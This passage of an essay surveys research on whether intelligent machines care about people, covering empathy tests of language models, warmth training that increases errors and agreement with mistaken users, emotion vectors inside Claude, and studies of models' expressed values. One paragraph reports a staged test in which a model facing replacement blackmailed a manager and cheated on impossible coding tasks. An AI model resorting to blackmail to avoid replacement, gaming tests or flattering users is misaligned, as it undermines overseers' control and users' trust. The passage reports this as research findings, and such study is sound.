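Müller and Cannon could answer that an agent that judges its goal only by that same goal isn't really questioning it. But humans who question a goal usually compare it with other things they care about. The sand counter may be bored, miss his friends or want other people's respect. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have nothing to compare that goal with. For it to reject the goal anyway, reason itself would have to supply a standard, and Müller and Cannon would then need an argument like Kant's or Gewirth's.

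So Dung's reply succeeds against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. It is less convincing as a forecast, because real machines may not have a single goal. A system trained on human writing could end up with many loosely connected goals. Reflecting on them might strengthen its concern for people, or weaken it if other goals conflicted with that concern and mattered more to the system.

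AlphaZero is harmless because it can act only on a board, so it doesn't show that instrumental intelligence is safe. A machine that could work out how to achieve its goals in business, politics and engineering might be very dangerous without ever questioning those goals. To deal with people, it would need to predict how they reflect on their own goals, but this wouldn't require it to reflect on its own in the same way.

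Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes three abilities that an AI would need to have an ethics of its own: working out moral principles, intending to act on them, and revising them when they prove inconsistent. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to expect that a general intelligence could work out and revise moral principles, but their argument does much less to show that it would intend to act on them.

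A simpler objection is that a truly intelligent system would take everyone affected into account anyway, because they could help or hinder it. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, answers that intelligence pursues a goal, whereas wisdom asks whether the goal is worth pursuing, and that designers must add wisdom separately. This won't persuade anyone who thinks intelligence includes such questioning, especially since Chang also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which they dispute. A better reply is that a system can take people into account without caring about them, as a burglar does when he finds out what time a family leaves for work.

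### Does understanding minds require sharing their feelings?

You can work out how someone feels by imagining yourself in their position. If you imagine a friend's humiliation vividly enough, you may feel some of it yourself, which gives you a reason to want it to stop. Some people therefore expect a machine that understood humans extremely well to share their feelings and care about them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that a mind could predict others without sympathising with them. Humans can use their own reactions as a guide to other people's because human brains are so alike. A machine with a very different design would need another method, because its own reactions, if it had any, would be a poor guide to ours. It could learn to recognise humiliation, for example, from records of what humiliated people say and do, much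 as a doctor learns to recognise an illness she has never had.

The evidence on human empathy also counts against the argument. Singer's group found that understanding others and sharing their feelings can vary separately even in humans. There is even less reason to expect the two to occur together in a machine that cannot use its own mind as a model for understanding others.

Sharing a feeling doesn't guarantee concern either. A person upset by someone else's suffering may walk away. If a machine felt distress whenever it modelled a suffering human, it could relieve that distress by thinking about something else or by avoiding anyone who was suffering.

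Heylighen adds that humans evolved the ability to understand other minds because it helped them cooperate or compete. A machine that cared about people would need a great deal of this understanding to help them well, but the same understanding also makes it possible to harm them efficiently. For example, a poker player tries to detect fear to exploit it, and a torturer has to know what causes pain.

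### Is intelligence ever free of values?

In an August 2026 paper, Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis. He argues, without appealing to moral facts, that knowledge and values evolved together in living things. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a prediction that the berry is poisonous and a motive to get rid of it. Animals notice what matters to their survival and ignore most of the rest.

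Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to give it some sense of what is relevant before it starts to calculate. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, and life outside chess offers far more possibilities. On Heylighen's account, language models get their sense of what is relevant from human writing, and absorb human moral values along with it. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not, in his view, suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

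But evolved values are not always kind. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he blames it for the struggle for status and for much of the violence in human history. A tiger also sees the world in terms of its own values, and it notices which deer in a herd is slowest. Even if intelligence always needs values, those values need not include concern for others.

A single goal can also give a machine a sense of what is relevant. AlphaZero learned to recognise positions that are promising only in the sense that they are likely to lead to a win, so it does not examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. Heylighen would probably reply that chess has fixed rules and a small board, and that one rigid goal would make a machine clumsy in an unpredictable world. He may be right, but a flexible machine could have a hundred goals that don't include human welfare.

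Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger, though it concerns what is likely, not what is possible. Models learn from people who mostly write as if murder were wrong. But they also learn from propaganda, swindlers' letters and the novels of the Marquis de Sade, so he is probably too confident when he puts the chance of the human-flesh factory at zero. He expects models to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with words such as "morally wrong". That would be evidence of the values they express, which may differ from what guides their actions.

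If he is right about language models, their concern for people comes from the writing they were trained on. That would be a reason to think machines can acquire concern without anyone deliberately putting it there. But it would not show that intelligence produces concern, since an equally intelligent model trained on crueller writing could have absorbed crueller values.

### Must intelligence reduce concern?

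Even if intelligence doesn't produce concern for others, none of the arguments above gives any reason to think that it destroys such concern. The orthogonality thesis contradicts the claim that intelligence must reduce concern, because if almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, a superintelligence could be devoted to human welfare.

The goal-keeping argument applies to kind agents as well as indifferent ones. Suppose an agent values only people's welfare. It expects to achieve 1,000 units of welfare if it keeps this goal and 600 if it comes to prefer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. Similarly, if someone offered a devoted nurse a pill that would make her brilliant but indifferent to her patients, she would refuse it because she cares about them. The more intelligent she was, the more clearly she would see what would happen to her patients if she took it.

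A kind machine could still lose its concern for others by accident. Bostrom considers a machine copied from a human brain, which might keep that person's motives as its abilities grew, but he warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt those motives. The cause would then be a faulty procedure, and a different fault might reduce the machine's intelligence without affecting its kindness.

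However, greater ability can make a machine behave less considerately if it never had any concern for people. The machine that calculates pi treats people well while it needs their electricity, and stops when it can generate its own. It would be as indifferent to them as before, but would no longer need them. To those people, it would seem to have become colder as it became more intelligent.

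## Do language models show empathy?

Researchers have tested language models for each kind of empathy, since we can't learn how existing machines treat people from arguments about possible minds. The models are good at working out what people feel, and readers often find their replies more compassionate than human ones. Testing whether a model shares anyone's feelings is much harder, and a compassionate reply doesn't show that the model is concerned about the person.

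### Working out what people feel

Between June and November 2024, Williams and Rosman gave eleven language models several tests that psychologists designed for people. In the Strange Stories test, the model reads about social situations, such as a white lie or a double bluff, and answers questions about what the people in them are thinking. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time, scored 4 out of 4 in every category. The weakest small model averaged 0.38.

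All three also scored higher than every human group in the comparison. The best group, British eight-year-olds, averaged 2.51. The groups were all children aged 5 to 12, so the result does not show that the models understand people better than adults do.

Another test describes a situation and asks which emotion the person in it would feel. A comparison group of 118 psychology students in Sydney got 71% right. GPT-4o got 80%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) did about as well as the students.

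The models were less consistent at recognising emotions from pictures of people's eyes. GPT-4o averaged 83%, compared with 67% for 200 master's students in Milan, though the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness in 6% of the happy faces. The students were better than all three models at recognising fear.

Psychologists have used some of these tests for many years, so the questions, or discussions of them, may be in the models' training data. Williams and Rosman rearranged the tests so that the order of the items would not help the models, but the models could still benefit from having been trained on the questions. Even so, the larger models generally did better, and developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so current models would probably score at least as well on tests of cognitive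 empathy.

### When a model fills in an empathy questionnaire

Williams and Rosman used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire to measure affective empathy. It has 16 statements about reactions to other people's feelings, and people rate how often each is true of them, from "never" (0) to "always" (4), for a maximum score of 64. Psychology undergraduates averaged about 45. GPT-4o scored 14, the highest of the eleven models, and five models scored 0.

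The questionnaire measures how a language model describes itself. A person filling it in can at least try to remember how they felt when a friend was in trouble, but a model produces the answer that its training has made most likely. Many developers train their assistants to say that they have no feelings, and these assistants will get a low score whether or not the claim is true. The same model, trained to play a devoted friend, could probably score close to 64.

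The scores of 0 are also suspicious. Half of the 16 statements describe a lack of empathy, and the standard scoring reverses them, so answering "never" to everything gives a score of 32. To score 0, a model would have to claim that it was always indifferent to other people and never moved by them. Five models from different developers seem unlikely to have all done this. The models may have declined to answer. Or Williams and Rosman may have added up the responses without reversing any, since they describe the score as the sum of the responses. In either case, the zeros are not evidence of callousness.

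Williams and Rosman attribute the low scores to the models' lack of genuine emotional experience. They may be right that the models lack it, but the questionnaire can't show this. They acknowledge that such questionnaires are a doubtful measure of shared feeling even in humans.

### Comparing replies by people and machines

Expressed compassion is easier to study, because people can judge replies without knowing who wrote them. In an influential early comparison, Ayers and colleagues (2023) collected medical questions and doctors' answers from a public internet forum and had ChatGPT answer the same questions. Medical professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also judged its answers more empathetic, according to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

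The comparison favored the chatbot because the doctors were answering strangers on the internet, perhaps between appointments, and wrote significantly shorter answers. Williams and Rosman fairly note that the result may show how overburdened doctors are rather than how little they care.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, looked for better human writers to compare with GPT-4. They wrote ten short descriptions of good and bad experiences and asked ten members of the public to reply to each one compassionately. Seven judges ranked the writers, and the researchers used only the replies of the five ranked highest. In two later experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers at a crisis line in Toronto. The researchers used all five replies that GPT-4 wrote to each description.

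In total, 556 people took part in the four experiments. Participants read each description with one human reply and one AI reply, rated both replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5, and chose the better one. Only some of them knew which reply came from the AI. The table shows how far the AI's average rating exceeded the human average.

| Experiment and human writers | AI's lead, labels hidden | AI's lead, labels shown |
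|---|---|---|
| 1. Selected members of the public | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2. Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3. Crisis line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4. Crisis line volunteers | not tested | 0.50 |

The AI did better in every comparison, and its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the third experiment, participants chose the AI's reply over the crisis volunteer's 74% of the time when the labels were hidden and 62% when they were visible. The volunteers' training did not seem to help much, since readers found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public.

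The volunteers, however, were trained for telephone calls, where they can hear a caller's voice, ask questions and wait in silence while someone cries. In the experiment they had to write a single message to a person who did not exist. The people rating the messages weren't suffering, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that somebody who needed comfort might judge differently. A written test also leaves out much of what people do to comfort one another, such as bringing soup or phoning again the next day.

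The length and polish of a reply could also mislead readers. In experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the human writers had, and they rated replies that seemed to have taken more effort as more empathetic. Judging empathy by effort is sensible among people, because a long and careful letter takes an evening to write, but a language model can produce one in seconds.

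The choice of human writers made a large difference too. In the first two experiments by Wenger and colleagues, five undergraduate research assistants each wrote 40 replies, which probably became tedious. Participants rated the AI's replies 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. The third experiment used replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' project, whose human writers were better, and the AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points. Inzlicht worked on both projects, so they aren't fully independent.

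Models also have an advantage over human writers in blind comparisons, because post-training often rewards the kinds of reply that people prefer. The comparison tests a model on something close to what its developers trained it to do, so its success is weak evidence that it would look after somebody's interests in other situations.

### How a label changes the value of a reply

The AI's lead shrank when Ovsyannikova and colleagues told participants who had written each reply, but both the label and the text differed in those comparisons. To separate the two, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and other researchers used only AI-generated replies in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). They told participants that either a human or an AI had written the replies. They conducted nine such studies, with 6,282 participants.

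People rated the replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Some participants suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human writer had used AI, and this suspicion lowered their ratings of the reply's empathy. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern across different reply lengths, response delays and several language models.

The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion or care, and less from those that emphasised understanding. Participants seem to have accepted that a machine could understand their situation, but to have discounted its claims to feel for them. This fits the survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, in which people gave a robot low ratings for its capacity to feel.

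Given a choice, people tend to prefer empathy from other humans. Wenger and colleagues offered participants two decks of cards, marked "HUMAN" and "AI", in which each card showed a reply to an imagined misfortune, such as finding that a parent had died in his sleep. In the first three experiments, participants took the human card between 57% and 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher when they did choose them. In the first experiment, a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

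People can reasonably turn down the replies they rate more highly, because a kind message from a person also carries information about the sender. If a colleague writes to you after a funeral, you learn that she thought about you and that she may cover your shift next week. When a chatbot writes the same words, you learn much less about what it will do.

### Training models to sound warmer

Warmer replies can also be less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They then used the rewritten replies to train five models, including GPT-4o and models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

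The researchers checked that the models had become warmer using a measure based on GPT-2, an older language model. It compares how likely a text is after the words "The friend said" with how likely it is after "The stranger said". Text that is relatively more likely after "The friend said" counts as warmer. This measures style, so someone who wrote like a friend in order to cheat the reader would also score as warm.

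Ibrahim and colleagues then gave the original and the warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In their abstract, they report that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the averages in the main text are smaller. Error rates rose by 8.6 points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The overall average was 7.4 points, which is still a large increase for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

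The warm models did worst when the user was vulnerable. In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the model, or how much was at stake. When the user was sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher when the user mentioned nothing personal. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warmth also made the models more likely to agree with a mistaken user, such as one who asks for the capital of France and says he thinks it is London. When users expressed a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

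Almost any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. When the researchers trained two models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, those models became little or no worse, and sometimes better. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but that explained very little of the difference. Simply instructing two models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

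This may mean that the models had too much empathy. People soften the truth for friends who are upset, and the models may have learned from human writing that comfort and agreement tend to go together. The large effect of sadness fits this explanation, since people most want to be gentle with someone who is sad.

But a chatbot does not help a sad person with chest pains by agreeing that it is probably nothing. A good nurse comforts the patient and still calls the doctor. In this sense, the warm models sounded more caring but showed less concern where it mattered. They probably still had most of the knowledge they needed, because their scores on the standard tests had hardly changed. The training rewarded a style of speech without rewarding care for the user.

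Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on examples of warm language but did not try to teach them to deliver bad news kindly, so their experiment does not show that warmth and honesty must conflict. A developer who rewarded both in training might produce a model that is warm and honest.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Tests of what a model writes cannot show how it arrives at its words. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They looked inside one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for patterns that correspond to particular emotions.

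While a language model processes text, each piece of the text produces a long list of numbers inside it, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 very short stories about each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the activations as the model processed the stories. For an emotion *e*, they calculated

*v*(*e*) = (average activations for stories about *e*) − (average activations across all the emotions).

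The subtraction leaves whatever distinguishes stories about one emotion, such as fear, from stories about emotions in general. The researchers also removed patterns common in unemotional text. They call the resulting lists of numbers "emotion vectors" and can measure how strongly each one is present when the model processes something new.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said his pain was gone after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still said he felt great. The model had detected a danger that the user had missed, which good cognitive empathy also requires.

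To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations or subtracted them, a method called steering. In one conversation, a user said that his paintings predicted the future and that he was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed, explained why people notice coincidences, and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. With the "loving" vector added, it told him that he had a profound gift. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly. Across many such conversations, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to give in to users, and subtracting them made it harsher.

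This agrees with what Ibrahim and colleagues found by a different method. The model's usual reply was both friendly and honest. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers aim for the manner of a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly.

Other vectors affected more serious behaviour. In a staged test, an earlier version of the model learned that a company planned to replace it and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" vector raised the figure to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" vector by the same amount lowered it to zero. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. A model's tone can therefore be a poor guide to what influences its actions.

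### Why this does not show that the model feels

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion causes the model to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and they did not investigate whether the model has any.

Their results give reasons for caution. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, and the researchers found no set specific to the assistant. Similarly, a novelist must understand despair to write a desperate character, but doesn't have to feel it. The vectors also track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers looked for a lasting state like this in the model and found none. Models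 also have no heartbeat or hormones, which some scientists consider essential to emotion.

None of this proves that the model feels nothing, since functionalists could argue that a very different system might have very different feelings. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from Luo Lab at Stanford University, says it is debatable whether such a model can teach us about emotion in brains, but that it could be useful to monitor models for signs of trouble and intervene, as a psychiatrist might. Such monitoring would work whether or not the model feels anything.

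The study suggests that the model's behaviour resembles compassion more than shared distress, which is another kind of human empathy. Sofroniew and colleagues tried eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a message from a user who had just lost his job and one from a user who had not slept and planned to drive all night. The "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied to each message, so the model did not simply copy the user's emotion. This result is not firm, because the researchers chose messages where copying would be out of place, and the tendency still needs to be checked in ordinary conversations.

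Most of the emotion representations appear to come from pretraining, which matters because some people think that a machine lacks concern unless someone puts it there. When a lonely user wrote that he no longer needed his family because he had the AI, the "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active both before and after post-training. Even without post-training, the model's response expressed worry about his isolation, though it also mentioned their "special connection". After post-training, the response expressed concern more directly.

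This seems to show that concern, or at least its expression, appeared before anyone trained the model to be considerate. But when the researchers asked the same pretrained model how it felt about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had made to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Its training text had evidently included material about AI assistants, and perhaps conversations with them, so it could have been imitating existing considerate assistants. The comparison cannot show whether the model learned to express concern from that material or from ordinary human writing.

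### Is empathy possible without feeling?

Some critics think none of these tests measure empathy, because nobody can empathise without feeling. Perry, who later worked with Rubin on the label studies, argued in 2023 that AI would never convey the essence of human empathy. When a friend listens to you, she spends time and emotional effort that she could have spent on something else, and you value her attention partly for that reason. A chatbot can give the same attention to a million people at once without giving up anything.

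Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that a doctor's emotional response to a patient helps her notice what matters to that patient, and that patients trust a doctor who is really moved by their situation. They think a machine can identify a patient's emotions but can only imitate this emotional response, however good its software becomes.

The label studies support Perry's description of what people value, but not her claim that they will always value it. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to her, argues that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient thinks of the person who empathises, since a parent's empathy is good for a child even if the child does not think it is genuine. The reply also criticises Perry for assuming that only human activities can be valuable to humans, and suggests that attitudes towards AI could change.

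The example of the parent is a good one, but it does not clearly support the view that a chatbot's empathy has value. If a child's opinion does not settle whether her mother's empathy has value, a user's feeling of being heard does not settle whether a chatbot's does. The mother's empathy may be valuable because of her feelings, or because she gets up at three in the morning when the child is ill.

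People who favour the second answer can argue that we should judge concern by what it does. They need only claim that a machine can have compassion in the practical sense, not that it has affective empathy. A machine could do, or fail to do, much of what Montemayor and colleagues want from a doctor, such as noticing that a patient is frightened and asking why.

If you know that a friend is upset by your suffering, you have some reason to expect her to help even when it is inconvenient and nobody is watching. A machine may feel nothing, so you need another reason to expect its help, and that is hard to find. Warm language is not enough, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained became warmer but gave worse medical answers. High ratings for compassion are not enough either, because the models in the blind comparisons did not have to give up any other goal to write a kind reply.

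## What values do language models express on social questions?

A kind reply to a grieving user is weak evidence of how a model weighs the interests of people outside the conversation, such as prisoners, refugees or taxpayers. To study this, researchers have asked models social questions and examined the opinions in their everyday answers. Both methods measure only the values a model expresses, which may differ from those that guide its actions.

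### Ways of asking

Suppose a researcher wants to know what values a model expresses about homeless people sleeping in tents in a city park. She could collect real conversations in which users asked for help with a letter to the council, and note which considerations the model raised. She could make it choose between two outcomes, "The city clears the park" and "The tents stay". She could give it a questionnaire about poverty that psychologists wrote for people. Or she could ask it to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly it agrees that the city should clear the park.

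All of these can mislead her. In real conversations the users choose the subject, so a model that mostly corrects spelling for angry residents has little reason to mention the people in the tents. A forced choice excludes "find them rooms first", which may be what the model would normally suggest. A score of 4 out of 5 might mean "yes, if there are enough beds", but the number leaves out the condition. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which models' answers to questionnaires changed with the language and with the order of the questions and possible answers.

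### What Claude values at work

The largest study of real conversations is Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). It started with 700,000 conversations that users had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called more for judgement than for facts. To protect users' privacy, the study used Claude models to read the conversations and list the values in Claude's replies. It counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a reply.

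The study found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These are the virtues of a good office worker, and someone could have all five without caring about the people their work affects. Values closer to concern for others tended to appear when the subject called for them. For example, Claude often brought up healthy boundaries in relationship advice and human agency in discussions of the ethics of technology.

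Claude supported the user's own values in about 43% of the conversations, suggested another way of looking at them in 6.6%, and resisted them in 5.4%. Strong resistance was most typical when users valued rule-breaking or moral nihilism, often while asking for help with something harmful such as hacking. Claude very rarely expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", and Huang and colleagues suspect that the users in those conversations had bypassed the model's safeguards.

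In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. If a model praises community spirit to users who already value it, we don't learn whether it would bring up the neighbours' interests with a user who hadn't considered them.

Claude may also be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's replies. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the values in a sample they checked, but it is easier to accept a label than to notice a missing one. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models. Other companies' models may express different values.

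### Limits on human rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used GPT-4.1 to help write scenarios that force a model to decide whose interests should give way, which everyday conversations seldom do. In each scenario, a government limits one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The limits range from mild, such as three months of compulsory community service with pay and housing, to severe, such as detaining people without charge on the basis of secret intelligence. The government acts in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. The 144 scenarios were translated to produce 1,152 in eight languages.

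Eleven models each wrote a paragraph in response to every scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated the paragraphs from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The models accepted mild limits more readily than severe ones, and they accepted severe limits more readily after a natural disaster than in normal times.

All the models limited economic, social and cultural rights, such as social security, more readily than political and civil ones, such as a fair trial. Samway and colleagues suggest that models may prioritize freedom from interference over entitlements that cost money. That explains only part of the pattern, because the rights models limited most readily included property and freedom of movement, which are both freedoms from interference. Perhaps the models had learned what governments usually do in emergencies. A flood can justify keeping people out of their homes but never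 torture, and freedom from torture was one of the rights the models protected most.

Most models endorsed limits more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The difference was largest for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. This may be because text in different languages contains different attitudes to government, or because developers did less post-training in some languages. Translation errors may also have contributed, since the researchers used Google Translate. In one scenario, a hurricane leaves much of the country without power, and the Chinese version uses a word for political power instead of electricity. A model might reasonably accept stricter measures in a country whose authorities had collapsed. But when Samway and colleagues translated the scenarios back into English, most of the meaning had survived, so such errors probably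 don't explain the whole difference.

A model's low score may not hold under different instructions. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 under normal conditions but came close to 5 when the researchers told it to be a staunch defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. The answer format also mattered. Four computer science students rated 20 of the scenarios, and no model differed significantly from them when it answered with only a number. When the models wrote paragraphs, nine of the eleven differed significantly, mostly by endorsing limits more readily. Four students are too few to represent people in general, and their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60, a wider gap than the one between any model and the students as a group.

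These scores also do not measure how kind or callous a model is. A government that orders people out of the path of a flood, for example, limits their freedom of movement to save their lives.

### Unequal treatment of groups

The rights scenarios refer only to "people", so they can't show whether models favour some people over others. Samway and colleagues cite work by Javed and colleagues, who found that models hedged or failed to affirm human rights more often for some groups than for others.

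A model can also reject every openly prejudiced statement and still treat groups differently in less obvious ways. Bai and colleagues (2025) report this finding in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Similarly, an employer may sincerely believe in equality and still keep choosing the same kind of applicant. His hiring record might reveal the pattern, but asking him about his beliefs would not.

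Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a similar approach with models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would account for all of a model's choices. In their method each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

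P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If the fraction is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either outcome. If it is 1, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would fit its choices well. The fit improved as models became larger, and the largest ones hardly ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggest that this is because they learned from much the same text.

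Consistent preferences can still be bad ones. To compare the value of different people's lives, the researchers asked about various numbers of lives and found that utility usually followed a logarithmic curve. For *N* lives from country X it was

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Suppose *a* is the same for two countries. Then *N* lives from X are worth as much to the model as *M* lives from Y when *a* ln *N* + *b*(X) = *a* ln *M* + *b*(Y), which gives

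*M*/*N* = e^((*b*(X) − *b*(Y))/*a*).

OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life from Japan as much as roughly ten from the United States. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny preferring the people of one country to those of another when asked directly.

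The curve is odd even without the differences between countries. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Human sympathy also tends to grow more slowly than the number of victims, but few people would defend that as a principle.

### Do these preferences belong to the model?

When Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, rephrased them, relabeled the options or put unrelated text in front, the preferences stayed much the same. But people don't normally ask a chatbot to choose between two states of the world for no reason, so Trhlik and colleagues made the choice part of a task. They had five models make the same choices, either with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

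The order of preferences stayed broadly the same between tasks, but the exchange rates changed. For example, the number of lives in one region that equalled one life in another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one, leaving a strong bias in the same direction, but it could reverse a rate of two to one. Rephrasing the question had much smaller effects.

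Trhlik and colleagues found something similar when they asked language models which of two countries had better "vibes", cooler people or a more interesting culture. Earlier researchers had put such questions to a small version of GPT-4o and concluded that it systematically favours rich Western countries. In the new study, the Claude, Mistral and Qwen models leaned towards poorer countries. All five models moved further towards poorer countries when writing a video script, and towards richer ones when the question had no context. So an audit that uses questions without context may find more bias towards rich countries than users would meet in practice.

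It is also unclear how much a model's ranking affects what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, had consistent preferences about whose lives to save, based on nationality and religion. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for something the model ranked high or low, such as saving the lives of a particular group. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which prize was at stake.

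The judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since entries written after a plea to take the competition seriously won 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse than usual when the money would go to a harmful cause.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will work for the outcomes it prefers. This is a good reason not to call GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities a goal. But an unequal ranking could still do harm by affecting a model's advice, even if it never motivates the model to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman mention an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations matched their preferences.

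### Compassion or partisanship

Mazeika and colleagues also had models choose between 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. For comparison, they had a language model imitate more than 30 politicians and typical party members, and recorded which proposals it preferred in each role. The models' own preferences were similar, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports that models lean left. The comparison depends on how well one language model can imitate politicians, and the forced choice prevented the models from giving both sides of an argument, as they might in ordinary conversation.

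People can agree that a model leans left and still disagree about what that means. Readers who oppose the death penalty may see a model's opposition to it as compassion for prisoners, some of whom may be innocent. Supporters may think that compassion for victims' families justifies the penalty, and that the model's answer is merely partisan. On immigration, one reader sees concern for migrants, while another sees less concern for low-paid workers who fear for their wages. These readers disagree about what a policy would do and whose interests should come first. None of them has to be indifferent to suffering, so a model would not be colder just because it leaned right.

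The human rights results don't fully match the views of the left or the right either. Many people on the left would object that models gave up social security more readily than civil liberties, and many on the right would object that they gave up property rights so easily.

A better test of even-handed concern would be to reverse the sides. If a model writes a moving letter for a conservationist who wants to protect wolves, it should be able to write an equally moving one for a farmer who has lost lambs to them. It should also be able to describe each person's worries in terms that person would accept. A model could pass this test and still have political preferences, as a good mediator does.

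Mazeika and colleagues suggest training models to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and report that using a simulated assembly based on American census data reduced political bias. This could make a model's values easier to defend in public, but it would not necessarily make them kinder, because most members of an assembly may care little about a group that few of them belong to.

### Do larger models express more concern?

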